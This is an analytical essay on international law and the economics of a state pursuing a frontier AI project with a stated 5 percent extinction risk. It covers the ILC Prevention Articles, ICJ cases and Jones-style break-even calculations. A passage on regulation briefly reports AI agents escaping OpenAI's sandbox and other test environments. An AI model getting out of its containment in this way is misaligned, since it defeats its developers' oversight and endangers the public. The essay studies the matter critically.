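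American rules are harder to describe. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. This secrecy makes it hard for another government to compare its own standard with the American one.

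China has regulated generative AI since August 2023 through "interim measures" for services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Unlike the American framework, these rules are compulsory, but much of their content covers what chatbots tell users. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 discusses humans losing control of AI, but it is only guidance.

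| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Sale or release in the EU | Planned release of a top model | Public service in mainland China |
| Main check | Providers assess and reduce systemic risks | Government access before release | Security assessment and registration |
| Binding? | Yes | Officially voluntary | Yes |

All three systems focus on release. The EU's Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and China's measures exempt AI systems that companies do not offer to the public there. Yet a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, as the escape from OpenAI's sandbox suggests. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that got out of test environments. Some lawyers think the Act's research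 exemption covers such cases.

If an EU government complained to the United States about dangerous training runs, the United States could therefore point out under factor (f) that European law does little about training runs either. The government would have a stronger case if it asked for the risk assessments and incident reports that the EU already requires from companies selling in Europe.

Some rules also depend on how much computing power a developer uses for training. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But 凤凰网 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Caputo (2025) had warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments' rules largely assumed AI would become more capable through larger pretraining runs. If State A used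 such a threshold, State B shouldn't treat falling below it as proof that a model is safe.

### A neighbor in the same race

Suppose State B has its own frontier project, which also carries a 5 percent risk of killing everyone, and neither government requires outside testing. State B asks State A to admit independent inspectors. State A objects that State B's own laboratories admit none, and factor (f) supports this objection.

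State B can answer a charge of hypocrisy by offering to admit inspectors too. The Commission thought international standards particularly relevant when states "wish to improve their existing standards", so State B doesn't have to reform its own rules before raising the subject. The two governments could agree that inspectors enter both countries' laboratories on the same day. If State B refuses the inspections it demands of State A, State A has a good reason to discount the request, but the hypocrisy of State B's government doesn't reduce the danger to its people.

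It would be worse if the two governments simply agreed to leave each other alone. State C, which has no AI project, is exposed to both. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one project kills everyone is almost 10 percent:

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975

State A can't rely on State B's low standards in consultations with State C, because State C is the affected State and never agreed to either project. Carelessness also doesn't become the proper standard just because both racing States are careless, just as Britain's own habits didn't set the standard in the *Alabama* case.

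### A neighbor with no AI industry

Most affected States have no frontier laboratories and therefore no rules for them. This doesn't mean they accept the risk, just as a landlocked country that probably has no rules for offshore oil rigs doesn't thereby accept oil spills. The Commission said that practice in other regions and international standards are particularly relevant when the States concerned have no standard of their own. State B can therefore ask for what the EU requires, or for the outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to admit, although State A might argue that a country without standards can't demand any.

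It can also point to its standards for "comparable" activities, such as nuclear power or laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency have set a target for existing reactors of no more than about one case of severe core damage in 10,000 years of operation. State A's 5 percent is 500 times the chance this allows in a single year:

0.05 ÷ 0.0001 = 500

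The comparison is rough because one figure is for a year and the other is for a whole project. It also favors State A, since most of the country's people would survive even the worst reactor accident.

State B might be tempted to pass a very strict AI law just before the consultations, since it has no laboratories for the law to burden. State A could reasonably give such a law little weight, because factor (f) refers to the standards that the affected State "applies", and State B would not be applying the law to anyone.

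State B could do better by regulating the models its own people use. If it required safety tests before any company, foreign or domestic, could sell a model there, it would be applying a real standard and accepting a loss, because some products would arrive late or not at all. State A could then hardly call the same tests unreasonable. But a sales rule would cover only the models companies want to sell in State B, and a laboratory in State A could lose control of a model before offering it to anyone.

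## Whether balancing can weaken the duty to prevent harm

Article 3 of the Prevention Articles requires State A to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to State B, but under Articles 9 and 10 the two states must also consider how much State A gains from the project. If a large enough gain can reduce what State A owes, Articles 9 and 10 weaken the protection that Article 3 gives State B. Governments raised this problem while the International Law Commission was drafting the articles, and the final text does not fully solve it.

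### The British and French objections

In March 2000 Britain told the Commission that it supported the duty of prevention and regarded it as existing law. But it feared that the articles on consultation and balancing "may have the effect of undermining" that duty. Britain assumed that states consult to choose measures that carry out the duty, not to reduce it, and asked the Commission to make this clear in the articles themselves.

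Britain's most specific complaint concerned factor (d), the willingness of each State to contribute to the costs of prevention. To Britain, the draft seemed to imply that a State of origin could choose whether to comply with Article 3 "in full or at all". If State A announced that it would pay for only half of the necessary safeguards, its own reluctance would become a reason to expect less of it. Britain wanted the Commission to limit factor (d) to cases where an affected State asks for more than Article 3 requires and offers to help pay for it, or else to delete the factor.

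France had objected more mildly in August 1999, saying that factors (c) and (f), on environmental harm and on the affected State's own standards, should not lower the threshold of prevention. Factor (f) could easily do so if a country with weak rules for its own factories had to accept equally weak rules in a neighbouring country.

Other governments wanted to give more weight to development. The Netherlands thought Article 10 should take account of the State of origin's economic interest in the activity. Turkey said the Watercourses Convention should have put the equitable use of rivers above the obligation not to cause significant harm. Some governments would therefore have objected to a clearer text, which may be one reason the Commission never wrote one.

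### Pemmaraju's answer

Delegates in the General Assembly's legal committee had asked whether the search for an equitable balance diluted due diligence. Pemmaraju, whom UN documents usually call Rao, replied in July 2000. According to the International Law Commission's draft report of that August, he said the balancing article took nothing away from the duty and only defined it "in a mutually acceptable manner".

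This reassures State B less than Pemmaraju may have intended. If the balance defines "all appropriate measures" as three safeguards when State B needed six, State B is worse off even though nothing was subtracted from Article 3. The words "mutually acceptable" help State B more, because they imply that the two governments define the obligation together, so State A cannot define it alone after State B has rejected its list.

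In the final commentary, the International Law Commission wrote that Article 3 complements Articles 9 and 10 and that together they form "a harmonious ensemble". The Commission evidently saw no conflict, but the phrase does not explain how the articles fit together. They would be in harmony if the duty of prevention always overrode the balance of interests, but also if the balance determined what the duty required.

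A change to Article 3 helps State B more. The 2000 draft required measures "to prevent, or to minimize the risk of" significant harm, which a State of origin could read as a choice between the two. The final version requires measures to prevent the harm "or at any event to minimize the risk thereof", and the Commission explained that the new words give priority to prevention. The final commentary on factor (d) is also close to Britain's view because it treats an affected State's contribution as payment for extra protection. But factor (d) itself hardly changed, and no article contains the clarification Britain requested.

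The Philippines had no nuclear power, but there were reactors on the southern tip of Taiwan, close to the Philippines' northern islands. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2643rd meeting* (2000) reports that in the debate that July, the Filipino member, Raul Goco, asked what his government could do with the new articles. Suppose it asked for a better cooling system and was told that Taiwan's factories needed cheap electricity. Whether that is a good reply depends on what balancing is for. Balancing might only help the two sides choose among cooling systems that are already safe enough, or it might help them decide how safe is safe enough, or it might determine whether the danger is lawful at all.

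### Balancing as a choice among sufficient safeguards

On Britain's reading, Article 3 sets a minimum and Article 10 helps states choose among the measures that meet it. Suppose two monitoring systems would make State A's model equally safe, but one costs half as much and the other is easier for State B's experts to inspect. The governments could weigh the lower cost against the easier inspection. They could also discuss precautions above the minimum. But State A could not cite a tenfold rise in incomes to justify falling below it.

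The structure of the Articles supports Britain. Under Article 9, states consult about measures to prevent significant harm or at any event to minimize the risk. Article 3 uses the same wording to state the duty, so the balancing seems to start from that duty. The Commission had also already considered the State of origin's interests when it defined the risks that the Articles cover. Neighbors have to tolerate harm that is less than significant, and the Commission said its definition was meant "to strike a balance between the interests of the States concerned". If State A could then use its interests to reduce its precautions against a risk that the Articles cover, those interests would be counted twice.

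Britain's reading may leave the states with almost nothing to choose. According to the Commission, minimizing a risk means reducing the possibility of harm to the lowest point. Usually only one plan does that. If State A had to adopt the safest plan regardless of the consequences, Article 10 would have little reason to mention the importance of the activity or its economic viability. The minimum must therefore be somewhat less strict than the safest plan, and Britain's reading doesn't explain how the states should find it.

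Under this reading, State A's options depend on what Article 3 requires by itself. The extra year of testing would halve the risk that remains after ordinary safeguards. If it is an appropriate measure, State A must do the testing, however valuable the project is.

### Balancing as part of due diligence

A second possibility is that the factors help determine which measures are "appropriate". Some standard is needed, because no government can spend without limit on making one factory safer. "Appropriate" also leaves more room for argument than the wording of earlier declarations. The Rio Declaration makes states responsible for ensuring that their activities do not damage the environment of others, and Alain Pellet, a French member of the Commission, regretted in 2000 that Article 3 was less strict.

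The history of the Articles supports this reading. The *Second report on international liability for injurious consequences* (Rao, 1999) records that Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first rapporteur, wanted standards of protection to take account of "the importance of the activity and its economic viability", which are now in factors (b) and (e) of Article 10. He also mentioned the affected State's own standards, which are now in factor (f). He therefore used much of what became the Article 10 list to decide how much protection a neighboring State should get.

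But the Commission's final account of due diligence does not include the profitability of the activity. It mentions the degree of risk, the state's resources, the size and location of the operation, the climate and the materials, all of which concern either the danger or the state's capacity to control it. Pemmaraju's 1999 conclusions also omit profitability, and he thought that the state of origin should carry more of the burden of proving that it complied.

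The reading is easier to defend if State A may count only the cost of a safeguard and not the value of the project. Suppose State A is considering two projects, each with a 5 percent risk of killing everyone. One would double incomes in State A and the other would raise them tenfold. For either project, a safeguard would reduce the risk to 1 percent at the same cost. If a project's value could lower the standard of care, State A might be allowed to omit the safeguard from the more valuable project, even though that project could more easily pay for it.

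If State A may weigh only the cost of safeguards against the risk, it could refuse a very expensive safeguard that reduced the risk by one part in a trillion. It would find it much harder to refuse a year of testing that halved the chance of killing everyone. State A might reply that the true cost of that year is the much higher income its whole population would miss, rather than the testers' salaries. That would bring the value of the project back into the calculation as a cost of delay, so State B should ask State A which costs it is counting.

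### Balancing as a test of whether harm is lawful

State A would gain most if balancing determined whether the harm itself was lawful. It could then argue that a large enough domestic benefit justified the danger to other states.

The best authority for the view that balancing can weaken the duty to prevent harm is the comparison of benefit and damage in *Donauversinkung*, which the Commission quoted in its commentary on factor (b). Colorado also kept its irrigation although it harmed parts of Kansas. State A could add that every industrial country exposes its neighbors to some harm.

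A careful state doesn't need this argument. If State A takes every appropriate measure and an accident still happens, it has not broken Article 3, regardless of the project's value. A test of lawfulness would therefore help State A only if it had failed to take an appropriate measure, and it is hard to see why the Commission would have wanted to protect such a state.

The International Law Commission also wrote the articles for managing risk before harm occurs, not for judging harm afterward. Ian Brownlie, its British member, drew this distinction between managing risk and state responsibility in the July 2000 debate. According to the Commission's record, he described the articles' subject as "non-dispute, pre-dispute situations". A state therefore cannot automatically use the factors meant for a negotiation as defenses in court.

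Article 9 preserves the affected State's rights if consultations fail. Article 18 leaves intact any obligations that States have under treaties or customary law, including the no-harm rule. According to a comment in the International Law Commission's draft report, Article 18 refers only to obligations under custom, "not to the freedom of action". State A therefore could not use Article 18 to put its freedom to develop AI above its duties.

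If the balance did determine lawfulness, State A could skip the extra year of testing, and even the ordinary safeguards, provided the gain was large enough. This reading has the weakest support in the Articles, and its supporters have to rely mainly on water law.

### Equitable use and significant harm on rivers

Lawyers who work on shared rivers have argued about a similar conflict for decades. The Watercourses Convention entitles each state to an equitable and reasonable share of a river's use, but also requires it to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to the others. These two rules can conflict when a downstream country has developed first. Suppose it takes 90 of a river's 100 units of water, and the upstream country, which takes 10, is equitably entitled to 30. To use its full share, the upstream country would have to take 20 units from the downstream farmers.

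If the rule against significant harm prevails over equitable use, the country that developed a river first can keep nearly all the water. Stephen McCaffrey, the Commission's rapporteur on rivers, argued in 1986 that equitable use should prevail, so that a state would commit no legal wrong if it caused harm while using only its fair share. The Commission's 1991 draft instead prohibited appreciable harm, and the commentary presumed that a use causing such harm was inequitable. By 1994 the Commission had replaced the prohibition with a duty of due diligence and accepted that an equitable use might still cause significant harm.

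The final treaty is a compromise. If significant harm occurs despite precautions, and the affected state has not agreed to the use, the state causing it must take all appropriate measures to eliminate or reduce the harm, with "due regard" for equitable use. Where appropriate, it must also discuss compensation. Many water lawyers think equitable use still takes priority over the duty to prevent harm. Others look for a middle way. Owen McIntyre, for example, gives environmental protection great weight when deciding which uses are equitable.

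State A could cite all this to show that international law sometimes permits a state to develop even when doing so significantly harms a neighbor. But the upstream country in the example has a right to the water it takes. The Prevention Articles contain a similar list of factors but no right to a share, so State A has no entitlement that it could exercise only by endangering State B.

Water law also treats danger to people differently from a shortage of water. In its 1994 commentary, the Commission called a use that causes significant harm to human health and safety "inherently inequitable and unreasonable". State A would be in a similar position to an upstream country that built a dam storing its fair share of the river but with a 5 percent chance of bursting and drowning everyone downstream. That country could hardly defend the dam by saying it had taken the right amount of water.

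### Balancing in the International Court of Justice

The Court has often endorsed a balance between development and environmental protection, but it has not accepted a large benefit as an excuse for taking less care.

*Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997) concerned dams and power plants that Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed by treaty to build on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing dangers to the environment. In 1992 Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river into a canal on its own territory. The Court found that both states had acted unlawfully. Czechoslovakia had deprived Hungary of an equitable and reasonable share of the river. Hungary had claimed an "ecological state of necessity", but the Court thought the danger was too uncertain. The International Law Commission noted that Hungary could also have dealt with the danger by other means.

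The Court told the parties to "look afresh at the effects on the environment" of the power plant and to reconcile economic development with environmental protection. State A might quote that as approval of balancing, but the Court was sending two governments back to negotiate how to run an existing plant. It did not rule that the electricity was worth the damage, and it stressed prevention because environmental damage is often irreversible. Hungary's defeat is also relevant to State B, because it shows that a vague fear is weak evidence. However, Hungary needed to excuse breaking a treaty, whereas State B would only be asking State A to take precautions.

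In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the Court said that the treaty between Argentina and Uruguay reflected the balance between economic development and environmental protection "that is the essence of sustainable development". But to decide whether Uruguay had taken enough care to prevent pollution, it examined the mill's location, technology and discharges and the quality of the river water, and compared the mill with the best techniques available in the industry. It found no conclusive evidence that Uruguay had broken its obligations to prevent pollution, and it did not reach this finding by weighing the mill's jobs and exports against the risk of pollution.

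The climate opinion of July 2025 follows a similar pattern. The elements of due diligence that the Court discussed included effective regulation, current science, international standards, precaution, risk assessment and consultation, but not the economic value of the polluting activity. The Court allowed for differences in what states can do, and called the standard for climate change stringent. It also said that a state might act unlawfully by failing to protect the climate from emissions, including by licensing fossil fuel exploration or subsidizing fossil fuels. Fossil fuels have been among the most valuable products in the world economy, so the opinion is hard to reconcile with the idea that large benefits make harm lawful.

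State A could fairly point out that the Court did not require every country to stop burning coal and oil at once. The Court said that the unlawful act is breaching the obligations that apply to greenhouse gas emissions, not emitting the gases as such. It also used sustainable development as a guide to interpreting those obligations. A state can therefore comply while some harmful emissions continue, and the cost of replacing a power station probably affects how quickly the state must act. But this argument is about how to reduce the harm, and the Court did not suggest that a country could do less merely because its oil was especially profitable.

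These decisions fit best with the view that balancing is part of due diligence, as long as State A counts the cost of safeguards and not the value of the project. Britain's stricter reading is still possible, because the Court has not had to decide whether expense alone can excuse a rich state for omitting an effective safeguard. All these cases concern the environment, but it would be odd if the duty required less care to protect human lives than to protect a river.

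### Going ahead and paying for the damage

A state might also accept that it is causing a danger and offer to pay for any harm. The clearest version of this idea is in a 1986 text by legal experts who advised the UN-backed Brundtland Commission. Article 10 required states to prevent or abate a significant risk of substantial harm across borders, but "without prejudice to" Articles 11 and 12, which contained exceptions.

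Under Article 11, if the cost of preventing or reducing a risk would far exceed the advantage of doing so in the long run, the State of origin could let the activity continue, but it had to ensure that victims received compensation if substantial harm occurred.

Article 12 dealt with harm that a state already expected. If the harm would be substantial but far less than the cost of preventing it, the states had to negotiate the technical and financial conditions for the activity. If they had not agreed after 18 months, either could take the dispute to conciliation, and then to arbitration or a court.

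For ordinary pollution, it can be sensible to let the polluter pay for the harm instead of preventing it. Suppose a smelter does $1 million of damage a year to crops across the border, and the only effective filter costs $50 million a year. The smelter could pay the farmers their full loss and still save $49 million a year. A New York court did something similar in *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), when it let a cement plant keep operating if it paid its neighbors permanent damages. The objection is that the neighbors are forced to sell their right to stop the pollution, and a court may set a lower price than they would have accepted.

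The experts' exceptions let a state proceed and compensate for harm only if the cost of preventing it was *far* greater than the advantage, so a safeguard that cost slightly more than it was worth would still be compulsory. But the text also counted "loss of benefits" as a cost. State A could therefore argue that giving up the project would mean losing a tenfold rise in incomes, and the more it expected to gain, the more easily it would qualify for an exception. State B would answer that the advantage of prevention is the survival of its people, and that State A has no right to decide what that is worth. State A would also be unable to meet the requirement to ensure compensation if the project killed everyone.

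In its general commentary, the International Law Commission quoted the experts' Article 10 but not their Articles 11 and 12. The 2001 Prevention Articles contain no similar exception, so State A cannot rely on them for a right to proceed if it pays compensation. The omission doesn't prove that the Commission rejected the idea, because it had decided in 1997 to deal with prevention first and leave compensation for later.

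In 1996 a working group of the International Law Commission proposed a draft that covered both prevention and compensation. Under that draft, a risky activity could remain lawful and still lead to compensation, so that the victim would not bear the entire loss. Several governments regretted that the two subjects were later separated, and the Netherlands asked the Commission to restore the article on compensation.

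Governments also disagreed in 1998 about who should pay after an accident that the State of origin had done its best to prevent. According to Pemmaraju's second report, China thought the operator must pay, while Argentina said that even full compliance with due diligence did not exempt the State. If China still holds that view, a Chinese AI laboratory would owe foreign victims compensation even if Beijing had supervised it carefully.

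The Commission returned to the question in its *Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (International Law Commission, 2006). The preamble recognizes that accidents may happen even when a state has met its duties of prevention. Under Principle 4, states should make prompt and adequate compensation available to victims, and should hold the operator or another suitable party liable without proof of fault. They should also require financial security such as insurance and, in appropriate cases, set up industry-wide funds. If these measures are insufficient, the state of origin should ensure that more money is available. The principles are not binding. The UN General Assembly took note of them and commended them to governments in *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006).

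They would help State B after a limited disaster such as a blackout, because its businesses could recover their losses without proving that the laboratory had been careless. State A would also have to require insurance or another financial guarantee before the launch, and insurers might all consider the launch riskier than the laboratory did.

But the 2006 principles leave the duty of prevention in place. They cover losses that occur despite that duty, and they do not let State A pay for harm instead of preventing it. If State A skipped the extra year of testing to save money and then compensated everyone harmed by a blackout, State B could still complain that State A had broken Article 3.

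## How much risk the benefits could offset, in numbers

An economist could treat State A's project as a gamble in which everyone in both states either becomes richer or dies. The break-even risk is the chance of death at which the expected gain equals the expected loss. On simple assumptions, it is between about 13 and 28 percent for State A, where incomes would rise tenfold, but only about 1.5 percent for State B, where they would rise by 10 percent. A 5 percent risk would therefore be worth taking for State A but not for State B.

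### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The method comes from Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines an AI that raises consumption per person by 10 percent a year. Each year of using it also carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up". People choose how many years (T) to run the AI and, if they survive, enjoy the higher consumption for good:

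consumption = today's consumption × e^(0.10T)

chance of survival = e^(−0.01T)

The model also needs a value for life. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Death counts as zero. Another year of AI is worth the danger until that ratio reaches ten, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk:

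10% ÷ 1% = 10

How soon people reach that point depends on how quickly they lose interest in extra money. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. In that case, they would run the AI for 40 years, until consumption was 55 times as high, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. But if the yearly risk were 2 percent, the ratio at which they should stop would be only five, and life is already worth more than that, so they should never start.

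Economists describe this attitude to money with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. At 2, well-being cannot rise above a fixed limit, however much money people have. People would then stop after four and a half years, having become 57 percent richer and accepted a 4 percent risk.

In a second version of the model, the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. These are the largest risks worth taking:

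| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction if well-being has a ceiling. Under exactly logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds "unappealing".

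### What longer lives add

The last column assumes that AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. This changes the results so much because people would be risking years of life to gain more years of life, and the ceiling doesn't apply to those extra years.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this idea much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He supposes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could give them 1,400. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk that it would kill everyone was below 97 percent. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

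But a patient agrees to surgery, and the mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. Bostrom's calculation also covers only people alive today and leaves out the possibility that the country leading AI development gains more than others.

State B would need much less than 1,400 years. If its people have 40 years left on average, a 5 percent chance of immediate death costs them two years of expected life. Medicines that gave the survivors another 2.1 years would make up for it:

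0.95 × 42.1 ≈ 40

State A might find it easier to offer such medicines than money. State B would have to believe that the medicines would work, that its people would get them, and that a safer, narrower AI couldn't have discovered them.

Life expectancy also does not capture the difference between many deaths and the end of a population. Jones's model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and that their view could justify taking less risk.

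### Later work and replies

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AI is coming and asks what safety is worth. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of economic output per person. Across millions of simulations, the best level of safety spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year, without counting future generations. In about a third of the simulations, the best level was zero, generally because the risk was very small or the spending did little to reduce it. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending against catastrophes. So if State A uses this kind of arithmetic to justify its gamble, it also has to accept what the arithmetic implies about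 safety.

The timing may also be worse for State A than a single tenfold jump suggests. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that "weak links", the tasks AI still can't do, will delay the large gains. Weak links could also bring the risks sooner, because someone who uses AI to break one, such as the security of a virology lab, can do enormous damage.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gets far more cautious results than Jones when well-being has a ceiling. It compares growth of 1.75 percent a year with 30 percent under AI. With a 3 percent discount rate, a planner would accept a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction under logarithmic utility, but only 0.28 percent if risk aversion is 1.5, and about 0.001 percent if it is 2.

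State B shouldn't rely on those last two figures. The results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence minimum, so they already have nearly all the well-being that money can buy. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, this puts subsistence at one dollar a year. With a more realistic minimum, growth would add more to well-being, so the acceptable risk would be higher.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, counters in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025) that studies of how the value people put on their lives rises with income imply a risk aversion of only 0.3 to 0.8. At those values, well-being would have no ceiling, and large gains would justify even larger risks than under logarithmic utility. This is a fair challenge to Jones's preferred range, but the studies compare ordinary incomes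 and can't show what anyone would risk to become ten times as rich.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes work like Jones's on different grounds, for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence will harm people. If it might leave them alone, catastrophe is less likely than misalignment. That would be a reason to revise the 5 percent, but it wouldn't change how much risk a given gain can offset.

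### Splitting the gains between two states

Jones's model has one population, which takes the whole risk and receives the whole gain. To split the gain, set everyone's present income at 1 and the value of their present life at 6 units, with death at zero. Under logarithmic utility, a person with income c has a well-being of 6 + ln c. If income grows by a factor of g and the risk of death is p, the gamble breaks even when

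(1 − p) × (6 + ln g) = 6

which gives

p = ln g ÷ (6 + ln g)

For State A, g is 10 and the break-even risk is 2.303 ÷ 8.303, or about 27.7 percent. For State B, g is 1.1 and the break-even risk is 0.095 ÷ 6.095, or about 1.6 percent.

The version with a ceiling uses a risk aversion of 2 and sets well-being at 7 − 1/c. A person's present life is still worth 6, but no income can raise well-being above 7.

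| Well-being | State A (income × 10) | State B (income × 1.1) | Infinite income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + ln c | 27.7% | 1.6% | 100% |
| 7 − 1/c | 13.0% | 1.5% | 14.3% |

For anyone who values money in this way, no amount of wealth would make up for a risk above one in seven, the last figure in the table.

These inputs are illustrative. The value of 6 is an American estimate, and nobody knows whether AI will multiply incomes by ten. State A's result depends heavily on the choice of formula. With a risk aversion of 0.5, which is within Lashkari's range, its break-even risk would be about 42 percent. State B's would still be 1.6 percent, because the formula makes little difference when the gain is so small. A 10 percent rise in income is worth about 0.1 units, compared with 6 for the life at stake. Even if a present life were worth only 3 units, State B would break even at about 3.1 percent,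 below the project's 5 percent risk.

The calculation also assumes that incomes would not grow without the project, which favors the project. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to include growth without AI. The same correction applies if narrower AI systems could make State A five times as rich without the danger. Moving from five times to ten would then justify a risk of about 8.3 percent under logarithmic utility and only 1.4 percent with the ceiling. With the ceiling, State A shouldn't take the 5 percent risk even if it considered only its own interests.

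### The payment State B would need

State A could try to make the gamble worthwhile for State B by sharing its gains. At a 5 percent risk, the survivors in State B need a well-being of 6 ÷ 0.95, or about 6.32, to make up for the chance of dying. That takes an income about 37 percent higher than today's under logarithmic utility, or about 46 percent higher with the ceiling.

The project itself would raise State B's income by 10 percent, so State A would have to pay the rest, about 27 percent of State B's present income in the first case and 36 percent in the second. In the model, the rise is permanent, so State A would have to pay this every year. If the two states had equal populations and started with equal incomes, State A could easily afford it, because its own income after the payment would still be more than nine times today's.

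Compensation costs much more when every other country is an affected State. There are about 23 people abroad for each person in the United States. If the United States were State A and everyone started with the same income, compensating all of them would reduce its income from ten times today's level to about 3.8 times under logarithmic utility, or about 1.7 times with the ceiling. The second figure is barely above the 1.46 times that its own people need to accept the risk. Real payments to poorer countries would be smaller because their incomes are lower, but a government that promised to compensate the whole world would still be giving up a large part of its gain.

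State B would also want a guarantee of payment, since most of the money would be due after State A had launched the project and become far more powerful. If State A then stopped paying, State B could not undo the risk it had already taken.

### A gain for the world can be a loss for State B

Without any payment, and with equal populations, the project changes each person's expected well-being as follows:

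| | Today | State A with a 5% risk | State B with a 5% risk | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + ln c | 6 | 7.89 | 5.79 | +1.68 |
| 7 − 1/c | 6 | 6.56 | 5.79 | +0.34 |

In both cases, State B loses even though the two states' combined total rises. State A could truthfully say that the project benefits the two states taken together, but State B would still have good reason to refuse it.

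Economists often defend such projects with a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. State A's project passes comfortably when the populations are equal, because State A could afford to compensate State B.

The test has a reasonable use within one country. A government that builds a road in one place and a hospital in another may leave most people better off over the years without compensating anyone for each decision, and it can use taxes to help those who keep losing. Neither argument works well for State A's project, because the two states have no common tax system, and if the project kills everyone in State B, they can't benefit from later projects.

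The Kaldor-Hicks test can approve a project that lowers the world's total well-being. With 23 people abroad for each resident of State A, logarithmic utility implies that each resident gains 1.89 units while those 23 people lose about 4.8 units combined. State A could still afford to compensate everyone, because a given sum adds more to the well-being of people whose incomes have risen by 10 percent than to that of people who are ten times as rich. The project therefore passes the test, but total well-being rises only if State A actually pays the compensation.

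### Putting a price on lives in different countries

Many cost-benefit studies add up money instead of units of well-being, which can hide State B's loss altogether. Economists usually value a life by what people pay, or give up in wages, to reduce small risks of death, and richer people can pay more. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), a reply to Jones, the economist Judith Chevalier notes that European income per person is about half the American level, and that estimates of the value of a life are also about half as high. An analyst who added these figures would count one American death as equal to about two European deaths.

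Suppose State A and State B each have 10 million people. State A values a life at $10 million, and State B, with a tenth of the income, values one at $1 million. The 5 percent risk is then an expected loss of $5 trillion in State A and $500 billion in State B, although everyone faces the same danger. By this accounting, a company could make a dangerous laboratory look safer by moving it from a rich country to a poor one.

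In the mid-1990s, economists working on a report for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assigned much higher values to deaths in rich countries than in poor ones, and the governments of developing countries objected strongly.

National figures are appropriate when a government is deciding how to spend its own budget. If a poor government spent as much on road safety as the United States, it might have to close hospitals, so it needs to know what its own people can afford. But when State A exposes State B to danger, the relevant amount is what State B's people would demand before accepting the risk. Their low incomes don't limit that amount in the way they limit what people can pay.

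One remedy is to use the same value for every life, as American agencies generally do for rich and poor Americans. Another is to give more weight to money that goes to poorer people. Under logarithmic utility, a dollar matters ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income, which would cancel the difference between valuing a life at $10 million and at $1 million.

Jones's formulas need care here too, because he fitted them to American incomes. With the ceiling, well-being falls to zero at one-seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, this implies that the billions of people who live on less would be better off dead, which they evidently don't believe.

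Jones and Bostrom both expect poor people to accept more risk for a chance at a much better life. That may be true when the gain is tenfold, but State B's gain is only 10 percent. Under logarithmic utility, State B's break-even risk would rise only from 1.6 to about 2.5 percent if its income were a tenth of the American level.

State A may also be unwilling to spend as much on saving foreigners as it spends on its own people. Chevalier notes that America's record of paying to save American lives doesn't show that it would pay to save lives everywhere. On Chevalier's rough estimate, American spending on asteroid defense implies a value of only $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the benchmark from Jones's work. Countries outside the United States and Europe spend almost nothing on asteroid defense.

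### Weitzman's problem with extreme outcomes

All these calculations treat the risk as a known number. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, argued that cost-benefit analysis can break down when the risk isn't known. Because there is so little evidence about extreme warming, the probability of damage may fall only slowly as the damage gets worse, which statisticians call a fat tail.

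Suppose that each time a disaster becomes three times as bad, its probability only halves. Each step then adds 1.5 times as much expected harm as the one before, and the total has no limit. If the probability fell to a quarter at each step, the total would be finite. Weitzman combined a fat tail with a common assumption that well-being falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under these assumptions, society should be willing to give up almost anything to avoid even a small chance of ruin, a result he called the "dismal theorem". He didn't think governments should take this literally, but he thought estimates of ordinary damage gave them false confidence.

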